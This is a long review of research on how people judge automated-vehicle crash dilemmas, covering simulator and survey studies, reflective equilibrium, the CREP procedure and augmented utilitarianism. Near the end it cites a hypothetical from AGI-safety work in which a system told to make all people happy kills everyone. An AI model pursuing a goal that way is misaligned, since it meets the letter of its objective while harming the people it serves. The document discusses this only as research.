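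*Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) used virtual driving to test how the number of people at risk affects drivers' choices. When one adult stood in one lane and two, four or six stood in the other, only 7 to 12 of the 189 participants hit the larger group. When the single adult stood on a pavement, most participants still drove there to spare the people on the road. The pavement made a visible difference only when two people stood on the road. With three or more, participants consistently drove onto it.

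In another set of trials, one lane ended at a cliff. The best-fitting pattern was that participants drove off it once there were at least five pedestrians in the other lane. This goes further than the surveys, in which people approved of such a sacrifice but did not want to buy a vehicle that would make it. However, participants risked nothing by driving off a virtual cliff. Some also said afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone, so hitting the group may have looked less harmful.

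### Does the format itself matter?

Surveys and driving simulations usually differ in their questions, participants and time limits, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the format. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, varied these features separately. In their first study, 85 people chose between single victims, both in a realistic street scene and in a bare version where words replaced the figures. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds to choose, while the rest used an ordinary screen with no time limit. A second study, with 93 people, compared slow and fast choices in virtual reality.

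Across all conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and elderly people about 10%. The format changed these figures little. The clearest exception was in the second study, where participants spared elderly people more often in the realistic scenes. This may just be because age was harder to see in the scenes than to read in the text, as some participants said they needed longer to tell elderly figures from younger adults. A time limit of 1.2 or 1.6 seconds weakened the preference for the young, but a limit of four seconds made no clear difference.

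In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop a trolley from killing five people is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. In one experiment that Pucci and Gagliardi review, 20% of those who read about the case judged the push morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it, but 70% of those who stood on a virtual bridge pushed. The two groups were made up of different people, with only 20 in each, but a larger repetition gave similar results. Another experiment found a much smaller gap for the ordinary trolley problem, with 77% diverting the trolley in text and 82% in virtual reality.

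One proposed explanation is that people who can see the victims think more about the outcome and less about the act of pushing. In a later experiment, however, making the deaths of the five more vivid had no significant effect. Whatever the cause, most crash dilemmas resemble the ordinary trolley problem more than the footbridge case, since the driver steers and does not push anyone.

Gros (2026), in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, compared text, images and 3D video, and concluded that immersive formats lead people to reason more about outcomes. This is compatible with the small effects in the 2019 experiments, where each lane held at most one victim, so a stronger wish to save the greater number could not have shown up in the results. Format probably matters little when people choose between two similar victims, and more when they must weigh the number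 of deaths against a rule about which actions are allowed.

There is also some evidence that drivers favour the choices onlookers find more acceptable. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, report a strong correlation between decisions in virtual crashes and observers' acceptance ratings. This means that the two measures rank the decisions similarly, but observers may still find the favoured ones unacceptable.

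### Passenger, pedestrian or observer

People who answer a survey about a crash usually imagine it from a particular position, even if the question does not assign one. In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) varied this position by showing 184 people virtual reality animations from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. Each participant saw the car veer towards one group and then towards the other, chose the more acceptable action, and rated their confidence in that choice from 0 to 100.

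Perspective made no significant difference when the choice was between two groups of pedestrians. Participants mostly preferred to endanger adults rather than a group with children, even when that put more people at risk. They also mostly preferred to endanger one person on the pavement rather than two on the road. Almost all agreed that the car should hit a parked van rather than two pedestrians.

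When a cliff replaced the van, participants no longer agreed. Overall, about 53% preferred to send the car over the edge, but the odds that an observer would choose this were 5.3 times the odds for a passenger. For example, if 30% of passengers had preferred the cliff, that ratio would mean 69% of observers did too. The overall figure is an average of groups that disagreed, and the researchers could have changed it by assigning more people to one of the roles. The van and the cliff both endangered the occupants instead of pedestrians, but people presumably expected the occupants to survive a collision with the van.

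The observer's view is not necessarily impartial, so it should not simply be adopted as the standard. Observers sided with the pedestrians on the cliff, but this does not make them right, and the experiment gives no evidence that they had thought harder about the case. When the choice was between children and adults, observers were among the least confident participants, whichever side they chose.

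A second study showed 368 people simpler animations online and varied how many people stood in the car's path. Approval of swerving into one pedestrian generally rose steeply once there were two. But among participants who viewed the scene as one of the pedestrians in the path of a human-driven car, approval rose only once there were three. This runs against self-interest, since the swerve would have saved them. It may be due to chance, because the experiment had so many combinations of conditions.

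In the running case, hitting the barrier carries a 0.6 chance of killing the passenger, which makes the case more like the cliff than the van. A survey that describes it from the passenger's seat may therefore get a different majority answer from one that describes it from the crossing.

### Asking the same person again

Surveys of moral judgment normally include each question only once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people would repeat their answers. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

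The larger of two studies analyzed answers from 52 people. Participants almost always repeated their answers when one patient had a clearly stronger claim, but on three controversial pairs of patients they departed from their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 gave the same answers throughout. If each answer is independent of the last, someone with a 14% departure rate who answers the same question twice has a 24% chance of contradicting themselves (2 × 0.86 × 0.14).

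Most of the instability in people's answers seems to come from close decisions rather than carelessness. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair, for example). They also changed their minds more often when their other answers implied that they gave the two patients nearly equal priority.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, between 6% and 20% of answers changed, depending on the pair. Some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, while others varied without a clear pattern. A person who has thought about the cases and decided that past crimes should not count has changed their view, and their later answer deserves more weight. A tired person who stops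 reading half the features may produce the same pattern. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from the choices alone, so they also need to ask for reasons.

Boerstler and colleagues studied kidney allocation, but they cite earlier research on dilemmas closer to the trolley problem, in which 8% to 20% of participants reversed their verdict on whether to sacrifice some people to save others. There is little reason to expect answers about automated vehicles to be much more stable.

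Such instability affects even averages over many people. If everyone is equally likely to slip, more answers flip from the majority to the minority than the other way, so the majority looks smaller than it is. Suppose 70% of people really favour sparing the young and 30% the elderly, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. The survey will then record 0.7 × 0.86 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 64.4% for the young. The average marginal component effect, which here is the difference between the two shares, shrinks from 0.40 to 0.29. In general, a slip rate of *e* multiplies the effect by 1 − 2*e*.

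People slip more on hard comparisons, which distorts the relative importance of the attributes in a way that a uniform slip rate would not. An easy attribute with a true effect of 0.40 and a slip rate of 1% would have a measured effect of 0.39, so it would seem about a third more important than an equally strong attribute with a slip rate of 14%. If an engineer took weights from these figures, the vehicle's decisions would depend partly on how hard the questions were to answer. The 2017 driving experiment shows a similar compression, with the spread between the most and least valued obstacles only half as wide in one-second trials as in four-second trials.

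### The same decision by a person and by a machine

If people expect the same of automated vehicles and human drivers, a rule for the vehicles could copy what people expect of the drivers. *Humans, machines, and double standards?* (2023) cites several studies suggesting that people want humans and machines to make similar choices in crash dilemmas. In two studies, Kallioinen and colleagues showed some participants a human driver and others an automated vehicle, and neither study found a significant overall difference between the two groups. Where the groups did differ, participants wanted the automated vehicle to minimise harm more readily. Approval of endangering the automated vehicle's occupant rose clearly once there were two pedestrians instead of one. For a human driver, approval rose clearly only at three pedestrians among participants in the occupant's position, and at four among observers.

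*Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle and colleagues, 2015) found a stronger contrast in a trolley-like dilemma where the agent was either a person or a robot. Participants expected the robot, more than the person, to sacrifice one individual for the good of many. They also blamed the robot more than the person for not doing so.

Experiments by Dong and colleagues gave different results. Participants read about an out-of-control car that could turn and kill one pedestrian or stay in its lane and kill two. The decision was made by either "Mr. Y", an experienced driver, or "X", an autonomous driving system described as equally proficient. The table gives the average permissibility ratings, out of 5, from the first experiment, combining ratings made before and after participants learned the decision.

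| Decision | Human driver | Driving system |
|---|---|---|
| Turn and kill one | 4.02 | 2.94 |
| Stay in lane and kill two | 3.03 | 2.43 |

The system that saved the greater number was rated slightly lower than the human who did not. Saving an additional life also raised the human's rating more (by 0.99 points) than the system's (by 0.51), although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. If people hold machines to a stricter duty to save lives, as Malle and colleagues found, one would expect the reverse.

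In the second experiment, with the cliff, participants already rated the human driver higher than the system when they knew only who would decide, at 4.00 against 2.27. Afterwards the gap was about half as wide, at 3.50 against 2.65. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because a driver who steers off a cliff sacrifices himself, whereas a system that does so sacrifices somebody else. When the decision was to stay on the road and save the driver, the final ratings were close, at 2.92 for the human and 2.77 for the system.

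These results are easier to reconcile because the studies asked different questions. Kallioinen and colleagues asked which of two actions was more acceptable, and people mostly ranked the actions in the same order whether the driver was a human or a machine. Dong and colleagues asked how permissible a decision was, and people mostly rated machines lower whatever they did. Studies of human drivers can therefore show a manufacturer which manoeuvre people are likely to prefer, but not whether the public will tolerate it from a machine. The participants also differed, as most of those in the virtual-reality study came from around a German university, while Dong and colleagues used a Chinese online platform.

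### Blame and the demand for extra safety

After a real crash, people want to know whose fault it was. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), by Awad and colleagues, presented hypothetical cases in which a car under the shared control of a human and a machine killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers warn that the public may react too weakly to faults in partly automated cars. The finding does not apply directly to fully automated vehicles, which have no human driver to share the blame.

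People also seem to want machines to be much safer than the average driver before they will accept them. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, attribute this partly to most drivers believing that they are better than average. Suppose the average driver has 10 crashes over a certain distance, an automated vehicle has 7, and a driver believes that their own figure is 5. To this driver, the vehicle seems less safe than driving themselves. If their true figure is 10, refusing the vehicle results in 3 more crashes over that distance.

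Some people who think they drive more safely than average are right. If a minority of drunk or reckless drivers causes a large share of crashes, most drivers are safer than the average. A sober, careful person can reasonably want a self-driving car to be safer than the average driver before letting it drive. That argument is weaker for pedestrians, who cannot choose which drivers they meet and who gain from any vehicle that is safer than the driver it replaces.

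A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how the public can react even when nobody is hurt. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes how a substation fire darkened traffic signals across a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, and vehicles stopped at dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Videos spread on social media, other drivers honked and cut around the taxis, and a member of the city's Board of Supervisors called for a hearing. Waymo later said its vehicles had crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections during the outage, and nobody was injured.

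Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, sees a double standard. On an average day, about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers, and those deaths got far less attention than the stalled taxis. He also cites Waymo's figure of 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have on the same roads. But human drivers make their mistakes separately, while vehicles with the same software can all stop at once for the same reason, perhaps in the way of an ambulance. Slotkin's numbers don't measure that risk, which was part of what people reacted to. People can accept that a fleet is safer on an ordinary day and still object to how it behaves in an emergency.

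### Checks before changing a theory

In the running case, suppose that 60% of respondents want the vehicle to stay in its lane instead of hitting the barrier. Before the designers change their rule to match, they should check whether most respondents still want this when the question is asked differently.

Designers can start with a version of the scene with one empty route. If 5% of respondents still choose to hit someone, and respondents slip equally often in the real question, the corrected share for the lane is (0.60 − 0.05) / (1 − 2 × 0.05), or 61%, which is still a majority. If the slip rate were 30%, the designers would have to question the survey itself, because respondents have evidently misunderstood the scene or had too little time. A scene with an empty route is also easier than the real question, so the slip rate should come from a question of similar difficulty to the real one.

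The next step is to vary the format by giving some respondents a written version and others a driver's-eye view, with at least four seconds to choose. Respondents should rate each manoeuvre separately as well as choose between them. Some should give their ratings after reading a short news report of the crash, because that is how most of the public will learn of the decision.

Roles need more care because the overall result depends on how many people answer in each one. Imagine that 80% of those who answer as the passenger prefer the lane, but only 35% of those who answer as a pedestrian on the crossing and 55% of observers do. With equal numbers in each role, 57% prefer the lane. If half the sample are passengers and the rest are split equally, the figure is about 63%, and if half are pedestrians, it is 51%. The designers should therefore report the figure for each role separately. A larger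 sample will not resolve this disagreement, because it is a conflict of interests. It needs a fair procedure, such as a choice behind the veil of ignorance.

A week or two later, the same respondents should answer again and explain any change. If many change their answers but in different directions, they probably find the case hard to decide, and the designers have little reason to overturn a well-supported theory because of it. If many move in the same direction and give similar reasons, the second survey is a better guide than the first.

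The designers should also ask the same question about a human driver. If people would let a human stay in the lane but not a machine, or the reverse, there should be a reason for the difference. A company that wrote its software years earlier can't plead panic, as a driver with half a second to react could. That may justify blaming the company more for a bad choice, but it isn't a reason for the machine to hit a different pedestrian than a human driver should.

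A judgment can pass all of these checks and still be a prejudice. In the 2019 experiments by Sütfeld and colleagues, participants favoured women over men in both text and virtual reality, and male and female participants did so to a similar degree.

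## When a theory should give way to public judgment

When people must choose whom to spare, they tend to favour women over men and larger groups over smaller ones. The preference for women looks like a prejudice, but the preference for larger groups seems a good reason to doubt any theory that conflicts with it. Designers need a principled way to tell such judgments apart, and the usual starting point is reflective equilibrium.

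### Reflective equilibrium, narrow and wide

In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls outlined a decision procedure for ethics. He started from the considered judgments of competent judges. These are people who are impartial, know the facts, understand the interests at stake with sympathy, and try hard to overcome their prejudices. A principle gains support if it accounts for their considered judgments. Rawls developed the idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he named it reflective equilibrium.

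Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out in *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022) that everyone already has moral convictions when they begin to think about ethics. People using the method of reflective equilibrium take these convictions seriously unless there is a specific reason to doubt them, and look for general principles that would explain why they are true. When a principle and a conviction conflict, either may have to change.

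Suppose an engineer accepts the rule of minimising expected deaths, but is sure that a vehicle should not drive at one person on the pavement to save two people on the road. The engineer can give up that judgment or add an exception to the rule for people on the pavement. An exception needs testing on new cases. If there were twenty people on the road, the engineer might find it too strict and adjust it. Once the principles and judgments fit together, the engineer has reached a narrow reflective equilibrium.

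A bigot can also reach an equilibrium, because prejudiced principles can fit prejudiced judgments. A wide equilibrium therefore also has to fit rival moral theories and background knowledge from science and philosophy. According to *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (2023), the background theories should give the judgments and principles independent support. For the engineer, evidence about how pedestrians would behave if vehicles sometimes mounted the pavement would count as independent support, because it does not come from anyone's moral judgment.

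Even a wide equilibrium could be a set of errors that happen to fit together. Defenders reply that nobody has a better method. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, whom Savulescu and colleagues quote, called reflective equilibrium "the only defensible method" and considered the apparent alternatives illusory. Someone who prefers to reason from a theory alone still needs a reason to accept that theory.

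### From one thinker to a whole public

Two people who start from different judgments may each reach a reflective equilibrium and still disagree, which is little help to a regulator who needs one rule for every vehicle. Some writers have therefore turned the method into a group exercise. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes a version in which the affected parties go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles, and technical, financial and legal considerations until everyone can endorse the distribution of benefits and risks without an unpalatable compromise. This might work for a hospital and its patients, but a traffic rule affects millions of people.

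Savulescu and colleagues propose a procedure called Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP). It begins with large surveys such as the Moral Machine and, where feasible, citizens' juries, in which small groups discuss a question in depth.

Analysts then screen the answers. Survey respondents are rarely competent judges in Rawls's sense, so the analysts discard judgments that depend on the wording, the order of the questions or the respondent's mood. They check that respondents understood the question, had time to reflect, and represent the population. They also compare what people say with what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do. Savulescu and colleagues would use small studies of behaviour to correct large surveys for such gaps. That correction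 is debatable for crash dilemmas, because a driver who saves himself in a simulator may sincerely believe he should not have, and his behaviour isn't obviously the better guide to his moral view.

The next step is to compare the remaining judgments with several ethical theories. Policymakers could use the most popular principles, which would make the policy more legitimate, or the theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, which would make it better justified. Savulescu and colleagues lean towards the philosophers' theories, but warn against relying on any that are unrelated to what the public thinks. The more theories a judgment fits, the more it should influence policy, both because officials can then justify the policy to more people and because it is uncertain which theory is right. Someone who gives utilitarianism a 40% chance of being correct, and contractualism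 and Kantian ethics 30% each, should think a policy that fits the first two has a 70% chance of being right.

Policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and lay people then deliberate about the results. They are supposed to represent the public and set their own intuitions aside. They dismiss any judgment that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. They also dismiss policies that neither the public nor most theories support. They then make a recommendation, which the democratic process can still reject. Savulescu and colleagues also want ethicists to audit the decisions that vehicles make once they are on the road.

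### Sex, numbers, age and disability

Savulescu and colleagues apply the procedure to three Moral Machine preferences and a fourth, about disability, from surveys on medical emergencies. They compare all four with utilitarianism, a contractualism based on the veil of ignorance, and a Kantian view that human dignity requires treating everyone equally. A German government commission adopted the Kantian view when it prohibited vehicles from distinguishing people by personal features.

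| Public preference | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Kantian equality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparing women over men | Against | Against | Against | Reject |
| Saving more people | For | For | Against | Adopt |
| Sparing the young over the old | For | For, at least when the age gap is large | Against | Unresolved |
| Sparing people without a disability | Depends on how the disability affects well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe | Against | Unresolved |

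The preference for sparing women was weak. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) gives its average marginal component effect as 0.12, which means that users spared the women in about 56% of the relevant dilemmas. CREP would reject the preference however strong it was, because no theory in the comparison supports it. But a utilitarian who favours the young for their remaining years has a slight reason to favour women too, because women live longer than men on average. Savulescu and colleagues avoid this conclusion by treating the two lives as roughly equal in future value, which seems sensible but requires a cut-off below which differences do not count.

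In the Intensive Care Lifeboat survey, 107 of 109 participants chose to save five people rather than one, and two wanted to toss a coin. A strict reading of Kantian equality requires the coin toss, but Savulescu and colleagues conclude that policy should follow the public and the other two theories in saving more people.

However, those two theories do not support the result independently. In the running case, a person behind the veil is equally likely to be either pedestrian, the bystander or the passenger. Their chance of dying is 2/4 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the vehicle stays in its lane, 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.20 if it mounts the pavement, and 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.15 if it hits the barrier. These figures are the expected deaths divided by four, so a contractualist who wants the best odds of survival will always agree with someone who minimises expected deaths. Replacing that contractualist with one who compares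 individual complaints might have reversed the two-to-one count. The number of theories behind the result is therefore weaker support than it appears, and the near-unanimity of the survey is stronger support.

Age is harder, partly because the preference for saving the young may not pass CREP's own screening. Savulescu and colleagues were reassured that written and pictorial dilemmas gave the same results. But according to Paulo and colleagues, when Bigman and Gray offered equal treatment as an option in their reworded study, 61.1% chose it and only 38.8% wanted to save the young. The preference is hardly robust if it shrinks this much when respondents get a third option.

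The theories also support a narrower rule than "save the young". In the Lifeboat study, participants chose between two infants with different life expectancies. They usually saved the one who would live longer if the gap was large, but tended to prefer a coin toss if it was as small as one year (40 years against 41). Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a vehicle might likewise favour a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old but not over a 20-year-old.

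Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, goes further in favouring the young. He notes that the public would save a 35-year-old over a 50-year-old even if each had 20 years left. There is no utilitarian reason for that choice, but one could argue that the younger person deserves more because they have had less life so far. Savulescu does not claim to have refuted the bioethicist John Harris's rival "fair innings" argument, on which everyone below a threshold of perhaps 70 or 80 years has an equal claim.

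The public may be misinformed about disability. Respondents favoured people without a disability over people with even a mild one, yet disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives, and most other people, including doctors, are bad at predicting this. Savulescu thinks permanent unconsciousness should count in allocating organs, sees a strong case for treating people who are blind, deaf or paralysed equally, and considers many other conditions a grey area. Leaving disability out of vehicles' decisions makes practical sense because their cameras could recognise a wheelchair or a white cane much more easily than permanent unconsciousness. A rule about disability would therefore mostly affect the people with the strongest case for equal treatment.

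### A filter or a two-way adjustment

CREP filters public judgments but does not revise the theories. In classical reflective equilibrium, a Kantian who learned that almost nobody would toss the coin might re-examine the theory, and perhaps conclude that equal respect for six people is compatible with counting them. Under CREP, the Kantian theory is only overruled on this policy.

CREP discards public judgments that no ethical theory in the comparison supports. This makes the procedure practical, because a regulator cannot wait for philosophers to settle their disputes, but it also prevents the public from correcting a mistake that all the theories share. If every theory had overlooked something important, a persistent public judgment might be the first sign of it, and CREP would discard that judgment. In his 2025 article, Savulescu allows for modifying the theories as well as the intuitions,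 but he admits that it is not clear how to decide which should change.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, propose a cycle for testing moral principles against people's intuitions. Researchers formalise a principle as code or a formula, and measure the intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public. They then compare the two on test cases, including simulations and unusual situations. Where they conflict, the researchers revise or abandon either the principle or the intuition and test again.

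Awad and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that allocates kidneys to the patients in the best general health. An evaluation shows that under this seemingly reasonable rule, poorer patients rarely receive one because they tend to have more illnesses. The designers then adjust the formula to reduce the disadvantage, and the discovery may also lead people to state a principle of fairness they already held. Sometimes the public's view should change instead. Most people do not know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is, and Awad and colleagues expect that telling them might bring their judgments closer to those of experts.

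The cycle is closer to Rawls's method than CREP is, but less complete. *Computational ethics* leaves open the practical steps for reaching equilibrium, and it warns that the researchers who dominate the field come mostly from rich Western countries. Designers may also revise whatever is easiest. If they add an exception to the code each time a survey goes against it, the principle will eventually be little more than a summary of the surveys and will no longer check them independently.

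### Are moral intuitions evidence?

Both procedures assume that an intuition about a case is some evidence of what is right. The philosopher Peter Singer rejected this in 1974. He argued that our particular moral judgments probably derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex, and customs that once helped a group survive. He therefore thought it best to forget about them and rely on theory.

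Savulescu and colleagues reply that theories also rest on intuitions. A utilitarian who says that everyone's pain counts equally presumably finds this plausible in itself, rather than deducing it from something else. Savulescu and colleagues accept that an intuition loses its force if someone traces it to prejudice or bias, but they want this shown for each intuition separately. This seems fair. Singer's history is a good reason to investigate the preference for women, but it does not explain away the wish to save five people rather than one.

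In *Of trolleys and self-driving cars*, Königs (2022) raises a narrower objection that is harder to answer. In the footbridge dilemma, most people think it wrong to push a man in front of the trolley to save five others, yet a majority would accept using a switch to drop him onto the track through a trapdoor. It is hard to see a moral reason for the difference, and philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that fits people's verdicts on all such cases. Königs infers that people are responding to morally irrelevant details. Because crash dilemmas are so similar to trolley cases, he would largely disregard intuitions about them, including the Moral Machine's results, and rely on general principles, such as that people who travel by car must not shift risk onto cyclists and pedestrians.

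He considers the objection that people may have derived their general principles from intuitions about cases. If so, relying on principles does not fully avoid the problem, though a principle that draws on thousands of ordinary cases may be more reliable than a verdict on one strange case. His argument still leaves room for public judgment, because surveys can ask about principles too. Bigman and Gray asked how vehicles should treat whole groups, and nearly everyone wanted men and women treated equally. In their reworded study, 81.6% preferred to save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment instead. So people still prefer to save the larger group when asked about principles, but they no longer favor women over men. It is unclear whether they still favor the young.

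### Does agreement make a judgment more credible?

Savulescu and colleagues think that an intuition gains support if people in many cultures share it and nobody has shown it to be biased. A calculation shows when such agreement is good evidence. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of judging a question correctly, independently of everyone else. A majority of three people is then right 64.8% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Combining judgments amplifies people's tendency to be right or wrong, and if they all learned the same prejudice, the assumption of independence also fails.

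Majorities have often been wrong about moral questions. Belief in the subordinate role of women, for example, was once almost universal, and Savulescu and colleagues concede that much moral progress may have come from using theory to challenge common intuitions. In a 2020 critique of the Moral Machine, Harris makes the possibility of majority error one of his main objections. He considers the experiment useless for deciding whom vehicles should spare, and calls it outrageous to settle such matters by sampling preferences.

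Paulo and colleagues respond that relying on individuals doesn't guarantee morality either, even if they are moral philosophers. In experiments, philosophers' intuitions also shift with the order and framing of the questions. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace the public's gut reactions with those of experts. It is less effective against Harris's demand for reasons, because philosophers' arguments might still be better than their intuitions.

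CREP meets that demand by requiring theoretical support as well as popularity. However, this protects against prejudice only to the extent that the theories are sound. Aristotle defended slavery, so a panel that consulted the leading philosophers of his time might have let that prejudice through. Paulo and colleagues also suggest distrusting a majority whose preference works against an identifiable minority. If 70% of a population is elderly and votes to save the elderly, the result may reflect only self-interest. By this test, a preference for saving more people is fairly safe, since nobody knows in advance which group they will be in.

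### Does public support confer legitimacy?

A policy can be legitimate without being right. In a democracy, a policy's legitimacy depends on whether the public had a role in making it, and elected representatives can legitimately pass an unpopular law. Savulescu and colleagues therefore claim only that public support is one reason for a policy, which other reasons can outweigh. Public support should matter most where reasonable theories conflict, because experts then have no agreed answer to weigh against the public's.

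In *When AI Ethics Goes Astray*, Hubert Etienne, a philosopher of AI ethics, argues that appealing to public preferences threatens democracy. He is criticizing computational social choice, which uses algorithms to combine many people's preferences into one decision. According to Rigley's (2022) summary of the article, Etienne considers the Moral Machine's users too unrepresentative and their answers too unreflective to guide real vehicles. He argues that people resolve moral disagreements by reasoning and debating, and that adding up uninformed beliefs does not produce shared knowledge.

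This is a strong argument against taking a vehicle's priorities directly from a poll. It is weaker against CREP, where debate follows the poll. But Etienne's point still applies if only officials and experts take part in the debate, because the millions of people who answered the poll would then have left the reasoning to a few dozen. Citizens' juries reduce that problem, but Savulescu and colleagues require them only "when this is feasible".

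Etienne also objects that vehicles are not moral agents, so leaving ethical decisions to them breaks the chain of responsibility. This objection would apply equally to a vehicle with a purely utilitarian or Kantian program. Rigley finds Etienne's general case against automated vehicles less convincing than Etienne's criticism of the experiment.

### From "is" to "ought"

Facts about what people think do not by themselves imply what anyone should do. Harris, quoted by Paulo and colleagues, likens the Moral Machine to settling the shape of the world by asking people which shape they would like it to have. Researchers have also used Moral Machine answers to infer how much value users place on each kind of victim. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that a vehicle using those values would inherit the users' biases, and that its designers would still want to know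 whether it was moral.

A vehicle that maximises the inferred values is not utilitarian in the classical sense, even if those values are called "utilities", because utilitarians care about the welfare of everyone affected. Saving the executive over the homeless person shows what the user values, but it doesn't show which of the two would have more happiness in the future.

Defenders of public judgment can avoid the gap by stating the missing premise openly:

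1. Most people judge, after reflection, that a vehicle should save the larger group.
2. Reflective judgments that show no sign of bias are evidence of what is right.
3. There is therefore some evidence that a vehicle should save the larger group.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is about its second premise. Harris's comparison is unfair to this version, because the Moral Machine asked what the vehicle should do, not which outcome would suit the user. That is closer to asking people what shape they believe the world is. Geographers have better evidence than such beliefs, but ethics probably has no evidence that does not depend on somebody's judgment. Harris has a stronger case against the words "after reflection", since many users answered quickly, as if playing a game.

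Paulo and colleagues mention another way to connect public opinion to moral truth. If moral truth depends on a group's beliefs and practices, as relativists hold, then a survey of that group is directly relevant. Savulescu rejects relativism because it would leave no basis for deep criticism of what the Nazis did, and the argument above does not depend on it.

### Applying the procedure to the red light

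In the running case, suppose 60% of respondents want the vehicle to stay in its lane because the pedestrians crossed on red, and this judgment survives the screening. A utilitarian considers the red light only if it affects the consequences, for instance if pedestrians would take more care once they knew vehicles would not swerve for them. Without such an effect, the utilitarian chooses the barrier, with 0.6 expected deaths against 1.0. A contractualist behind the veil has the same initial preference, but can also argue that people who break a rule made for everyone's safety deserve less protection. A Kantian who forbids steering towards uninvolved people would rule out the pavement, and also the barrier if the passenger counts as uninvolved.

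The public and perhaps the Kantian therefore favour staying in the lane, the utilitarian favours swerving into the barrier, and the contractualist could go either way. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for resolving such a pattern. They suggest giving more weight to the theories that best match the public's views, which would favour staying in the lane. But the public's opinion would then count twice, once as a judgment and once in the weights of the theories. The deliberators also need to know how much the red light should matter. Someone might want the vehicle to stay in its lane for two pedestrians but swerve for five, and simply accepting or rejecting the public's judgment does not allow for that.

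## Extending utilitarianism with publicly weighted values

Like utilitarianism, augmented utilitarianism scores every option and chooses the best, but its score covers more than welfare, and the weights come from people who represent society. Because the score is a weighted sum, the red light can matter to some degree without deciding every case.

### Scoring the action as well as the outcome

Aliman and Kester (2019) developed the framework in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* to address a different problem, that a highly capable AI system might achieve its stated goal in a way nobody wanted. In one of their examples, a system whose goal is to make all people happy kills everyone, because then nobody is unhappy. Defining happiness more carefully does not solve this, since a world without people also contains nobody who fails to flourish.

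Aliman and Kester trace the problem to scoring only the final state of the world. The killing would horrify people, but their horror does not affect the score. Aliman and Kester propose scoring the whole transition from the starting situation, through the action, to the result, as judged by an "experiencer", someone who imagines or experiences it. This changes the classical utilitarian function U(s′), where s′ is the resulting state, to an augmented function Uₓ(s, a, s′), where s is the starting state, a is the action and x is the experiencer.

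Two manoeuvres that each kill one adult have the same U(s′) if their results are otherwise the same. An experiencer can still judge it worse to drive onto the pavement and hit a bystander than to brake in the lane and hit someone who stepped into the road.

Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, support this approach with dyadic morality, a psychological theory that people condemn an act more strongly the more clearly they see an intentional agent damaging a vulnerable victim. A function that models such judgments therefore needs information about the agent, the action and the victim. Virtue ethics concentrates on the agent, deontology on the action and consequentialism on the outcome, so Aliman and Kester consider each too narrow on its own. The separate agent-deed-consequence model divides moral judgment similarly.

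### How an ethical goal function works

An ethical goal function is a formula that scores possible actions by weighted moral attributes. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, give its simplest form:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ uᵢ(Aᵢ(x))

Here x is the state of the world that a manoeuvre would lead to, and Aᵢ(x) is the amount of attribute i in that state. The function uᵢ turns this amount into a score, and wᵢ is the attribute's weight. The vehicle adds up the weighted scores for each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre with the highest total.

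In the running case, suppose the two attributes are expected deaths and expected deaths among people who broke no rule, each with a weight of 0.5. An attribute's score is the negative of its value. Both pedestrians crossed on red, so the second attribute is 0 if the vehicle stays in its lane, and the total score is −0.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 0 = −0.5. Hitting the barrier scores −0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.6, so the vehicle stays in its lane.

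Different people would choose different weights. Aliman and Kester propose that each member of society distribute a total weight of 1 among the attributes, and that the function add up everyone's scores. Lawmakers can impose legal rules as constraints. People then only have to agree on the list of attributes, the method of adding, and a way to check the results.

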